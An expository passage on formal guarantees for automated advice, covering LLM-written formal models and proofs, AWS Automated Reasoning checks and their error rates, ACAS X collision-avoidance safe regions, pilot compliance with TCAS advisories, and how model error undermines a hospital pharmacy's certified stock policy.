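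Researchers are trying to make certificates easier to find. Many controllers fail certification, and the failure does not show how to retrain them. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore trains the controller and its certificate together, which steers the controller towards behaviour that the method can certify. Trial-and-error learning often produces a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each state, giving less weight to later rewards. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) reuses this function to build a certificate. If the only reward is for being in the target, the value rises on average as the system approaches it. Subtracting the value from its maximum then gives a number that falls on average, as a certificate requires.

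They prove that this also works for continuous systems, under conditions that include a limit on the average time to reach the target. Their experiments used only small grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function by solving equations. A neural network only approximates the value function, so the result would still have to pass the check at every point. The method also covers only requirements that the policy satisfies with probability 1, so it can't be used for the pharmacy, where every policy carries some risk of running out.

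## When a language model writes the model, the plan or the proof

The neural networks in the nine-room building only produced controllers and certificates, and a checker could reject any that were wrong. A large language model, an AI system that generates text and code, can produce plans and proofs that a checker can reject in the same way. But it can also write the formal model or the specification, which the checker uses without verifying.

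Suppose a language model writes the linear program for buying 100 vials from suppliers A (£10 a vial) and B (£12), but leaves out A's limit of 60. The solver recommends buying all 100 vials from A for £1,000, with a valid proof that no order is cheaper. The proof is that every vial costs at least £10, so 100 vials cost at least £1,000. But A can supply only 60 vials, so the cheapest possible order costs £1,080. If the language model had started from the correct linear program and proposed the same order, the checker would have rejected it for exceeding A's limit.

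### Plans and proofs

Language models can now write long proofs with little help. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) used them to formalise the certificates with which Dold and colleagues prove that no lower-cost plan exists. Traytel interactively steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the basic definitions and the central theorem, which states that a valid certificate rules out lower-cost plans. Claude Fable 5 then did the remaining, larger part "without requiring much interaction", including the proof that a finished A* search yields a valid certificate.

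The proof assistant Isabelle checks every step of the proofs, so readers do not have to trust the models that wrote them. Readers still have to check the definitions, because Isabelle does not check whether they describe planning correctly. For example, if the models had defined actions that only add facts and never remove any, a box carried from the pharmacy to the ward would then be in both places. Isabelle would still accept valid proofs based on that definition.

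A theorem can also be empty if its assumptions contradict each other, because then anything follows from them and no real task satisfies them. Traytel rules this out by giving a small planning task that satisfies each set of assumptions. The entry also lists where it differs from the original paper. For example, it replaces one rule for deriving constraints with a more permissive one, so it confirms that the certificates prove what they should but does not confirm how long they are.

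Isabelle does not check ordinary prose. In the 28 June version, Traytel's abstract expanded STRIPS, the basic format for action-based planning, as "Simplified Theory of International Planning Representation and Scheduling". The July version has the correct name, Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. The mistake was harmless, but a similar one in the description of a theorem could mislead anyone who reads only the description.

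### From policy text to verdict

Companies use Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, to check a chatbot's answers against their own rules, for example on refunds. The service uses language models to translate text into logic and a logic solver to reach the verdict. A planning tool that took its rules from written policies would need the same steps, although the service itself does not plan. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works.

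A company first uploads a document that contains its rules. The service splits the text into passages, a language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules, and the service merges the results. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a parental-leave policy with this rule:

*If the employee works full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, then the employee is eligible for parental leave.*

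Staff can then inspect the rules, in logical notation or in English that the service generates from fixed templates, and test them on examples.

Suppose an employee tells the chatbot that they work full-time and have been at the company for 18 months, and it answers that they can take parental leave. Several language models independently translate this exchange into premises (full-time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible). A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. If enough of them agree, the solver compares the claim with the rules and returns a verdict.

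| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the claim |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |

Here the claim is valid, and the service also returns the rule that supports it. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports its findings, so the company's own software must decide whether to show the answer.

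Small differences in wording can change the verdict. If a part-time employee asks and the chatbot refuses, the verdict is "satisfiable", because the rule does not make part-time employees ineligible. If the company meant that nobody else qualifies, the translation has dropped the word "only". A "valid" verdict also covers only what the variables can express. AWS warns that the service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is fake.

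The solver is most useful when several rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a pensioner has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. Entry costs $35.75 after the senior discount, a processing fee and tax, so a chatbot answers that the money is not enough. But visitors can pay part of the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credits reduces the discount, but 15 of them still bring the total down to about $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025 endorsed the chatbot's wrong answer.

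### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" but does not define accuracy. An and colleagues report the closest published figure, 99.4% "soundness", which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals.

They tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved an answer 10 times, which is 0.6% of all decisions, but a service that never approved anything would have 100% soundness. This service approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. By the usual definition of accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, it scored 42.4%.

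An and colleagues chose their measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a wrong answer will get through. Someone who has just received an approved recommendation needs the 5.6% figure instead. All ten errors occurred even though three translations had agreed. Since the solver's logic is sound, the errors must come from the translation of the policy, the translation of the answer, or a mislabelled example.

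| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Logic, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree, no logic | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, mostly because the service approved fewer answers. At the old error rate, 179 approvals would have included about 14 wrong ones, so only about four of the 17 avoided errors came from a lower error rate. The last row shows that language models judging the answers directly were wrong in about the same share of their approvals as the service with one translation.

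Nobody had corrected the automatically translated policies used in this test. In a case study on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours revising the rules. Before the revision, the service approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct answers and no wrong ones. This is encouraging, but only about a third of the test questions were new to the revised policy, and a true error rate above 10% could easily produce no errors in 20 approvals.

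A chatbot can also revise a rejected answer and resubmit it. On real policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Each round gives a mistranslated answer another chance to pass, so a company that allows revision should measure the error rate afterwards.

### How often translations are wrong

The largest recent test on optimisation problems is *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 language models 561 problems described in words, such as allocating resources or routing vehicles. For each problem, the language model wrote code that built a formal model, and the solver Gurobi then looked for the best solution. The researchers compared the value of that solution with a verified answer. Gurobi reported an optimal solution in 4,602 of the 6,171 attempts, and 338 of those solutions (7.3%) had the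 wrong value. The table shows four of the language models, including the best and the worst by this measure.

| Language model | Solutions reported as optimal | Wrong value | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 522 | 10 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 470 | 23 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 478 | 36 | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 369 | 56 | 15.2% |

Most of the other failures were visible, because the code crashed or the solver found no optimal solution. The 338 matter more here, since a solver could have issued a valid certificate for each of them. Newer language models probably make fewer such errors, but the true number may be higher than 338 because, as *OptArgus* (2026) points out, a faulty model can have the right optimal value by accident. If the pharmacy needed only 50 vials, the linear program without A's limit would still give the correct answer of £500. The error would appear only when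 the pharmacy needed more than 60.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested translation from natural language into PDDL, the usual language for action-based planning. The language model received the possible actions and had up to three attempts to write the starting state and the goal. A translation passed if it was well-formed, a planner found a plan, a validator confirmed the plan, and another call to a language model judged the translation faithful. The researchers then compared the result with a reference translation, which a tool in actual use would not have.

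On one collection of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, all 59 of GPT-5.5's translations passed, but four were not equivalent to the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 got all 60 right. Both results are far above the 24.8% to 34.2% that the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still quotes for the same collection. However, the task descriptions were structured much like PDDL, and users rarely write that way.

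Tasks with numbers or durations were much harder to assess. GPT-5.5 passed every check on 59 of 60, but only four of its translations matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, 56 passed and 15 matched. A mismatch does not prove an error, because a task can have several correct translations, so the real error rate is known only to within a wide range. Typical problems included omitting starting quantities and omitting or misstating what the plan should minimise. The second problem could lead to a proof that a plan is the fastest when the user wanted the cheapest.

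Language models can translate informal language accurately. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six language models on goals written by video-game testers. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. However, they had to translate only goals, not a whole situation. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on optimisation problems that combine several requirements. It wrote optimisation models that a solver could solve in 91.1% of cases, but only 0.5% were correct. Results vary so much between tasks that a builder has to measure the error rate on requests from the tool's own users.

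Suppose a tool mistranslates 3% of 1,000 requests and finds a proof for every one. A perfect checker accepts all 1,000 proofs, but 30 of them concern a different problem from the one the user described. Up to 30 users therefore get bad advice with a valid certificate, though a faulty model sometimes yields a good plan anyway, as with the order for 50 vials. A better checker would not help, because nothing in the certificates distinguishes these 30 from the rest.

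### Ways to check a translation

Experiments can check a language model's translation against a correct one, but in practice users need the model because they don't have a correct translation. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately determine whether a specification is right. Lahiri is writing about software, where the task is to turn what someone wants into specifications that a machine can check, but planning has the same difficulty. Automated checks can expose some errors, and good questions can make the specification easier for the user to judge.

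A specification should accept correct results and reject wrong ones, and test cases can check whether it does. In an example from Lahiri, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automated test found the gap by replacing correct results with wrong ones and checking whether the specification still accepted them. In the pharmacy, a specification that only forbids uncleared drivers from carrying controlled drugs has the same flaw, because a plan with no deliveries satisfies it.

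A language model can also write the test cases. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), it produces concrete examples that should satisfy or violate each requirement, and a solver checks them against the formal translation. This can reveal a translation that has turned "every driver must have clearance" into "some driver must have clearance". An example in which one driver has clearance and another does not should fail, but the faulty rule accepts it. If the language model misinterpreted the requirement, though, its examples may contain the same error.

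*Changing the data.* *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tests models using changes to which any correct model must respond in a predictable way. If supplier A's stock falls from 60 vials to 50, the cheapest order of 100 should rise from £1,080 to £1,100. If the model omits A's limit, the cost stays at £1,000, which reveals the error. The test works only if the limit affects the cost, because an order for 40 vials would cost the same with or without it. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a method of this kind raised the share of correct models from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus, but more than two thirds were still wrong.

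In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The researchers tested this on Texas laws about transport and wildlife. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is right. If the first translation into logic drops supplier A's limit, an accurate English version will omit it too, and the second logical version will match the first.

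The English version therefore also needs to be compared with the original request. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) uses language models to do this for both the formal model and its solution. Explaining the solution helps because "buy 100 vials from A" plainly conflicts with a request that gives A's stock as 60. But language models are unreliable judges. In Rosa and colleagues' experiments, the language model judging faithfulness agreed with a human reviewer in only 13 of 24 cases, and three of the 12 translations it accepted were unfaithful. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining AI with exact checkers, likewise concludes that even strong AI judges accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%.

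People can do better if the English is accurate. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes which requests a computer-access policy allows. A language model simplifies the description, and the tool measures how closely the simple version matches the policy. If the match is too poor, the tool shows the exact version instead. In a user study, this raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task.

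*Comparing independent translations.* Amazon's results show that three translations can agree and still be wrong, which limits this method as a filter. Disagreements are more informative because a solver can turn them into a question. Suppose the hospital allows "one express order a week", and one translation uses calendar weeks while another uses any seven-day period. The tool can then ask whether the pharmacist may order on a Friday and again on the following Monday, which only the first reading permits.

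TiCoder, a programming tool that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short programming tasks, so a pharmacist answering questions about stock might benefit less, although a question about Friday and Monday requires no knowledge of logic.

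Some questions have no answer in the source document. In the airline case, the policy offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one, so the airline has to decide.

Builders can also reduce the number of translations that need checking. If a language model writes a new formal model for every request, each one may contain a new error, and nobody has time to review it before the afternoon's vans leave. It is safer to have the language model draft the rules once, such as who may carry which drugs, and have the pharmacist review and test them before use. An ordinary program can then add each day's drivers and deliveries. An error that survives the review will affect every plan that uses the faulty rule, but people have only one model to search and can take their time.

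## When people do not follow the advice: collision warnings for pilots

The pharmacy's guarantee assumes that the pharmacist places an express order every time the tool recommends one. Aviation is a good place to check whether people follow advice that consistently. Researchers have proved the conditions under which a collision warning system gives safe advice, and radar has recorded how pilots respond to such advice.

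Large passenger aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When another aircraft comes dangerously close, it tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration has led the development of a successor, ACAS X. Both systems advise only on vertical movement and normally rely on the pilot to carry out the advice. They are designed to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

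### How ACAS X chooses its advice

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that ACAS X is built around an MDP, whereas the designers of TCAS worked from the geometry of flight paths. A state combines the relative position and speeds of the two aircraft with the last advisory and an estimate of whether the pilot is following it. The actions include giving no advisory and giving one of 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The model contains probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty, and each advisory carries a small one because it disturbs the pilot.

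The developers then work backwards in time, starting just before the aircraft pass each other, when the expected penalty for each advisory is easy to calculate. They use those results to calculate the expected penalties one step earlier, and so on. This produces a table with a score for every advisory in every state. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the table entries closest to the current situation and picks the advisory with the best score. It sometimes corrects the scores first, for example when the ground is close.

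A table that is optimal for this MDP can still give unsafe advice. Alerts carry a penalty, so the best policy may delay one for a few seconds. The MDP also only approximates continuous flight. And if two aircraft are already too close, no advice can help. Jeannin and colleagues therefore used a separate model of how aircraft move to determine in which situations a given advisory provably prevents a near collision.

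### The safe regions

For each advisory they derived a *safe region*, the set of situations in which following that advisory keeps the aircraft apart. Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same altitude, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. If the pilot responds at once with an acceleration of a quarter of *g* (the acceleration due to gravity), the aircraft gains about 4*t*² feet in *t* seconds until it reaches the advised rate at 3.1 seconds, after which it has gained about 25*t* − 39 feet. The pilot may climb faster, so this is the lowest path that complies with the advisory. On this path the aircraft is 100 feet up after 5.6 seconds, so the situation is in the safe region if the other aircraft takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

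Real pilots take time to react. During the delay, the proof allows the aircraft to accelerate up or down at as much as a third of *g*, since the pilot may have been about to change altitude anyway. This makes a large difference to how early the advisory has to come:

| What the pilot does | Time until the aircraft is 100 feet higher |
|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 seconds |
| Flies level for five seconds, then responds | 10.6 seconds |
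| Accelerates downwards at a third of *g* for five seconds, then responds | 29.7 seconds |

Jeannin and colleagues used the same logic that described the warming vaccine container to prove that the regions are safe. In their model, the pilot can choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the system can issue new advisories as often as it likes, provided each is safe when issued. They also wrote each region in two equivalent forms. One refers to every future moment and suits the proof. The other consists of inequalities about the present positions and speeds, so a program can check an advisory with simple arithmetic, without predicting flight paths.

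The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. It is the only one nearby and has no collision avoidance system of its own.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g* or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. If the system strengthens an earlier advisory, the limits are three seconds and a third of *g*.
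- The pilot keeps following the advisory until a new one arrives.

The researchers justify assuming straight flight paths by saying that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. They do not need to know how often pilots respond as assumed, because the theorem covers only the cases where pilots do.

### Checking the real table

The table they examined, from a development version called run 13, covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advisories. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 97.7% of these points were "safe or unresolvable", and at the other 2.3% a different advisory would have been provably safe. The 97.7% includes points at which no advisory passes the test, so it does not measure how many points the proof covers.

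A longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), counts the two groups separately. The team applied the basic test to about 196 billion points at which the pilot had not yet received an advisory, varying the pilot's delay and the accelerations. The table's advice failed the test at about 15 billion points where a provably safe alternative existed, and no advisory passed at another 10 to 13 billion. The proof covers the advice at the remaining points, roughly 86% of the total.

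One of the failures shows how an advisory can create the danger it should prevent. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two are closing at 200 feet per second. If neither changes course, they will pass in 20 seconds with the climbing aircraft 560 feet above the other. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once gains another 68 feet and levels off. The other aircraft descends 500 feet in the 20 seconds, so they pass only about 32 feet apart.

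In a very similar case from the 2015 paper, the main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would pass each other, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. They had also found the problem independently in simulations, which weakens the claim that only a proof could have revealed it. However, the exhaustive comparison gave them billions of other cases from which to build tests.

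Many of those cases were harmless. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, whereas the basic safe regions require the first advisory to be enough alone. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived wider regions that allow for one follow-up. Between 32 million and 899 million failures remained, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. In one of them, the table's advisory for a descending pilot is to keep descending while another aircraft comes down faster from 300 feet above. The strongest descent the system can order is too slow to escape, but an order to climb would have worked.

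The comparison took eight days on a cluster of ten computers. It covers only the points in the table, not the interpolation between them or the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight. The researchers call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

They discussed with the developers three ways to build the proof into the system itself. The MDP could penalise advice outside the safe regions, the final scoring in flight could do the same, or a separate component could replace such advice just before it reaches the pilot. The separate component gives the strongest theoretical guarantee, and builders of other tools can copy this design.

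### When the other aircraft manoeuvres

When a collision is possible, the assumption that the other aircraft will fly straight is doubtful, because its pilot may also be trying to avoid one. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) models the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. In some versions of the model, the other pilot can change vertical acceleration at any time, up to a fixed limit. In another, the other pilot can repeatedly change how fast the aircraft approach each other horizontally, but cannot turn around and give chase. The proofs cover every sequence of these moves, including hostile ones.

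The pilot who receives the advice has to do more in return. If the other aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to an eighth of *g*, the proof has the pilot accelerate at a quarter plus an eighth of *g*. The aircraft then separate at least as fast as they would if the other one flew straight. In the simplest version, the pilot has to keep accelerating at an eighth of *g* after reaching the advised rate, in case the other aircraft is doing the same. The pilot's aircraft must be capable of this, so the proof does not apply if the other one is much more agile.

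The guarantee has also changed. Jeannin and colleagues proved that *every* response that complies with a safe advisory avoids a near collision, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues proved that *some* compliant response does. The older theorem covers a pilot who follows the advisory with the standard acceleration of a quarter of *g* if the other aircraft flies straight, but the newer one may not cover that pilot if the other aircraft manoeuvres. The newer guarantee is based on a more realistic model of the other aircraft, but it requires more of the pilot. It still assumes that the system knows the other aircraft's position and speed exactly.

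### What pilots do with the advice

TCAS is designed around the same standard pilot. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, the algorithms are designed for a pilot who responds to the first advisory within five seconds at a quarter of *g*, and to later ones within two and a half seconds. The danger of responding differently was already clear in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. That November, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, warned in its *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) that wrong responses seriously reduce the safety benefit of such systems.

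EUROCONTROL later used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to measure how pilots respond. According to an early summary reported by FlightGlobal, eight seconds after the first advisory, pilots were following it correctly in 38% of cases. In 24% their response was inadequate, and in 33% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the one advised. Associations of pilots and air traffic controllers called the trend alarming.

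Edition 2.2 of *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and scores pilots' responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory requires. Method B compares it with the speed a standard pilot could have reached by then. The table shows how often pilots followed the advisory.

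| Advisory | A, after 8 seconds | B, after 8 seconds | A, after 12 seconds | B, after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 30% | 21% | 21% |
| Descend | 25% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 42% | 69% | 68% | 68% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 44% | 62% | 58% | 57% |
| All | 37.9% | 55.0% | 55.1% | 53.7% |

The methods give different results at eight seconds because pilots cannot complete some advisories in that time. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. A standard pilot reacts after five seconds and then slows the descent by about 483 feet per minute every second. At eight seconds the aircraft is still descending at about 650 feet per minute. Method A can record this as a movement in the opposite direction, whereas Method B counts it as following. Four seconds later the pilot has had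 time to level off, and the two methods give the same result.

Method A therefore classifies 34% of responses at eight seconds as opposite, and Method B only 1%. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many responses as opposite, but they want data from aircraft recorders before choosing between the methods. The industry's guidance now includes both, according to *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA*. This makes the 38% in the early summary a poor estimate of how many pilots ignore advisories. Method B is more useful for the proofs about ACAS X because it tests almost exactly the pilot behavior that the proofs assume.

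By that measure, about 55% of responses satisfy the assumption. Another 4% were stronger than necessary, which the basic safe regions allow, so the share may be closer to 59%. A further 31% were in the right direction but too weak or too late. Most pilots respond, but the theorem does not cover roughly four in ten responses.

The low figures for climb and descend advisories are more worrying than the average. Level-off advisories often go to aircraft that were going to stop 1,000 feet apart anyway, and pilots may wait to level off until they reach their assigned altitude. A climb or descend advisory usually requires pilots to change what they were going to do. Of the 35 pilots who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, 20 had still not responded after twelve and two were moving the wrong way. For the other 13, the advisory had ended.

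Pilots did no better at following second advisories that called for a climb or a descent. Under Method A, they responded too weakly or in the opposite direction to 18 of the 29. The wider safe regions depend on pilots following such advisories.

Radar cannot record why a pilot did not comply. Compliance was poor at high altitude as well as at low altitude, where a common explanation is that pilots can see the other aircraft and judge for themselves. Airline pilots complied more often than business pilots (59% against 40% under Method B). In radar data from the United States, pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. American crews may disregard an advisory if they believe that following it would be dangerous, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it. The international pilots' association warns that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be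 the one on the display.

Following the advice seems to help. In the closest encounters with a climb advisory, aircraft passed an average of 625 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed it and 297 feet when the pilot did nothing. For descend advisories, the distances were 393 and 250 feet. But only seven of these pilots followed the advice, so the averages could easily be due to chance. The radar data are also imprecise, with one update every four seconds, and they concern TCAS, the older system. Pilots may trust ACAS X more if it gives fewer unnecessary alerts, or they may keep the habits they formed with TCAS.

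On some flights, pilots get no advice from the collision avoidance system, TCAS. Over two weeks of airline flights, 0.6% had TCAS in a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions, and on 1.4% it was out of service, switched off or missing. Even so, Schäfer, Olive and colleagues (2019) say in *OpenSky Report 2019* that mandatory collision avoidance systems have significantly reduced the likelihood of mid-air collisions. A warning system can save many lives even if the assumptions behind a proof about it hold only some of the time.

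### Letting the autopilot respond

An obvious solution is to automate the response. Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies TCAS advisories automatically, which regulators first approved for the A380 in 2009. An autopilot does not need five seconds to react, and it can hold the required acceleration precisely. It could also carry out the more demanding strategy of Cleaveland and colleagues, which few pilots could be expected to work out in an emergency.

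The European radar study cannot show whether automation has improved compliance, because it groups aircraft by type and not by whether they have this mode. Under Method B, pilots of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of advisories, and pilots of the newer Boeing 737s followed 54%. Michalski and Drozdowski do not consider the difference meaningful.

Automation also removes a safeguard. In the "do not climb" case, a pilot who ignored the advice would have passed 560 feet above the other aircraft, while an autopilot would have obeyed it. Automation helps if the main problem is that people respond slowly or weakly to good advice, but it may do harm if the advice is sometimes wrong in ways that a person can notice. The argument for automating collision avoidance is strong, because pilots have only seconds to assess the advice and radar data show that their responses are often inadequate. The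 argument is weaker for a pharmacist, who has hours to assess the advice and may know things about the supplier that the model leaves out.

### What ignored advice does to the pharmacy's guarantee

In the pharmacy, it is easy to calculate what partial compliance costs. Suppose that each time stock is low, staff follow the advice to place an express order with probability one half and otherwise wait. Let *q* be the risk of running out, starting from low stock. Then:

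*q* = 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4*q*) + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3*q*)

This gives *q* = 0.125/0.66, or about 18.9%. From full stock the risk is 0.4 times as large, or 7.6%. The table shows other compliance rates.

| How often staff follow the advice | Risk from full stock | Risk from low stock |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| 92% of the time | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| 75% of the time | 5.5% | 13.7% |
| Half the time | 7.6% | 18.9% |
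| Never | 11.4% | 28.6% |

The guaranteed limit was a risk of at most 10% from either state. It holds only if staff follow the advice at least about 92% of the time, and a hospital should not assume they do without measuring it. But even half-followed advice cuts the risk from full stock by a third, from 11.4% to 7.6%. A hospital could therefore find that the tool clearly prevents shortages even though its certified limit does not hold.

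The tool can also certify a limit that allows for partial compliance. If the model includes a 50% chance that staff follow the advice, limits of 8% for "full" and 20% for "low" pass the usual check for an MDP certificate. From "full", the average after one step is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. From "low", it is 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08) + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 0.193. This guarantee is weaker than 10%, but it describes what the hospital can expect if the 50% figure is right. Similarly, the ACAS X table depends on whether the pilot seems to be following the last advisory.

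The calculation assumes that staff ignore advice at random, regardless of anything else about the shortage, but in practice they have reasons. A pharmacist might skip the order after hearing from the manufacturer that a delivery is coming, in which case the refusal does no harm. Or staff might skip it when the wards are busiest and the drug is being used fastest, and then the true risk could be higher than any figure in the table. A hospital should therefore record why staff reject a recommendation as well as how often. Frequent rejections for the same reason may mean that the model is missing something.

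Builders can also choose advice that people are more likely to follow. If staff would place an express order only half the time but would almost always agree to restrict the drug to urgent cases, recommending the restriction might prevent more shortages, even if recommending the express order would work better when staff always complied.

### Do people decide better with a guarantee?

Experiments on this question have mostly used prediction sets, the lists of possible answers that conformal prediction produces, rather than certified plans. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised controlled trial that compared two kinds of set with the same guaranteed rate of containing the right answer. One kind had a fixed length, while the other was short when the program was confident and long when it was not. People were more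 accurate with the sets of varying length. Since the guaranteed rate was the same for both, the benefit came from what the sets showed about each case.

The benefit also depends on the task. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a large online experiment on labelling images. Prediction sets were no better than simpler displays for easy images, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for images unlike those the program had learned from, especially when the sets were short. However, the guarantee is least secure for such unfamiliar cases, because it requires new cases to resemble the old ones.

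Neither experiment required people to accept the program's suggestions. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) tested such a requirement with 2,751 participants. People who had to choose from the set of suggested answers performed better than people free to choose any answer. This supports restricting people to the suggested answers, at least for tasks like the one in the experiment, where everything relevant was on the screen. It does not support doing so in cases like driver C's new clearance, which the pharmacist knew about but which was missing from the tool's data.

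## How a valid guarantee fails in the world

A pharmacist who follows every recommendation can still run out of the drug more often than the certificate allows, because the hospital's real supply may behave differently from the model. *Model error* is any difference between the model and the world that affects whether the guarantee holds in practice. Some kinds become obvious the first time they matter, while others can go unnoticed for years.

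### Kinds of model error

The policy is to place an express order whenever stock is low. Its certificate guarantees that the risk of running out is at most 4% from full stock and 9% from low stock. The table shows the policy's true risk when the world differs from the model. The checker accepts the certificate in every row because the model has not changed.

| Kind of error | How the world differs | Risk from full stock | Risk from low stock |
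|---|---|---|---|
| None | It doesn't | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Wrong numbers | Stock runs low more often, and more express orders fail | 10.9% | 19.8% |
| Missing mechanism | A recall can remove the full stock at once | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Bad input data | The stock record misses low stock one time in five | 5.0% | 12.6% |
| Use outside the stated range | Deliveries of this drug rarely resume | 31.0% | 34.5% |
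| A world that responds to the advice | Forty hospitals order at once | 25.0% | 62.5% |

In the row with wrong numbers, full stock runs low with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4, and 10% of express orders fail instead of 5%. The risk from low stock is then *p* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.55 × *p*, or 19.8%, and the risk from full stock is 0.55 times that, or 10.9%. Neither input is wildly off, but together the errors more than triple the risk from full stock. The hospital may not notice for a long time, because even at this higher risk there is a 32% chance that ten shortages in a row pass without the drug running out.

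The recommendation can still be the best one available when errors in the numbers have made its guarantee false. If only the failure rate of express orders is wrong, the guarantee that the risk is at most 10% becomes false once the true rate exceeds 6.25%. But ordering remains better than waiting as long as the rate is below about 19%.

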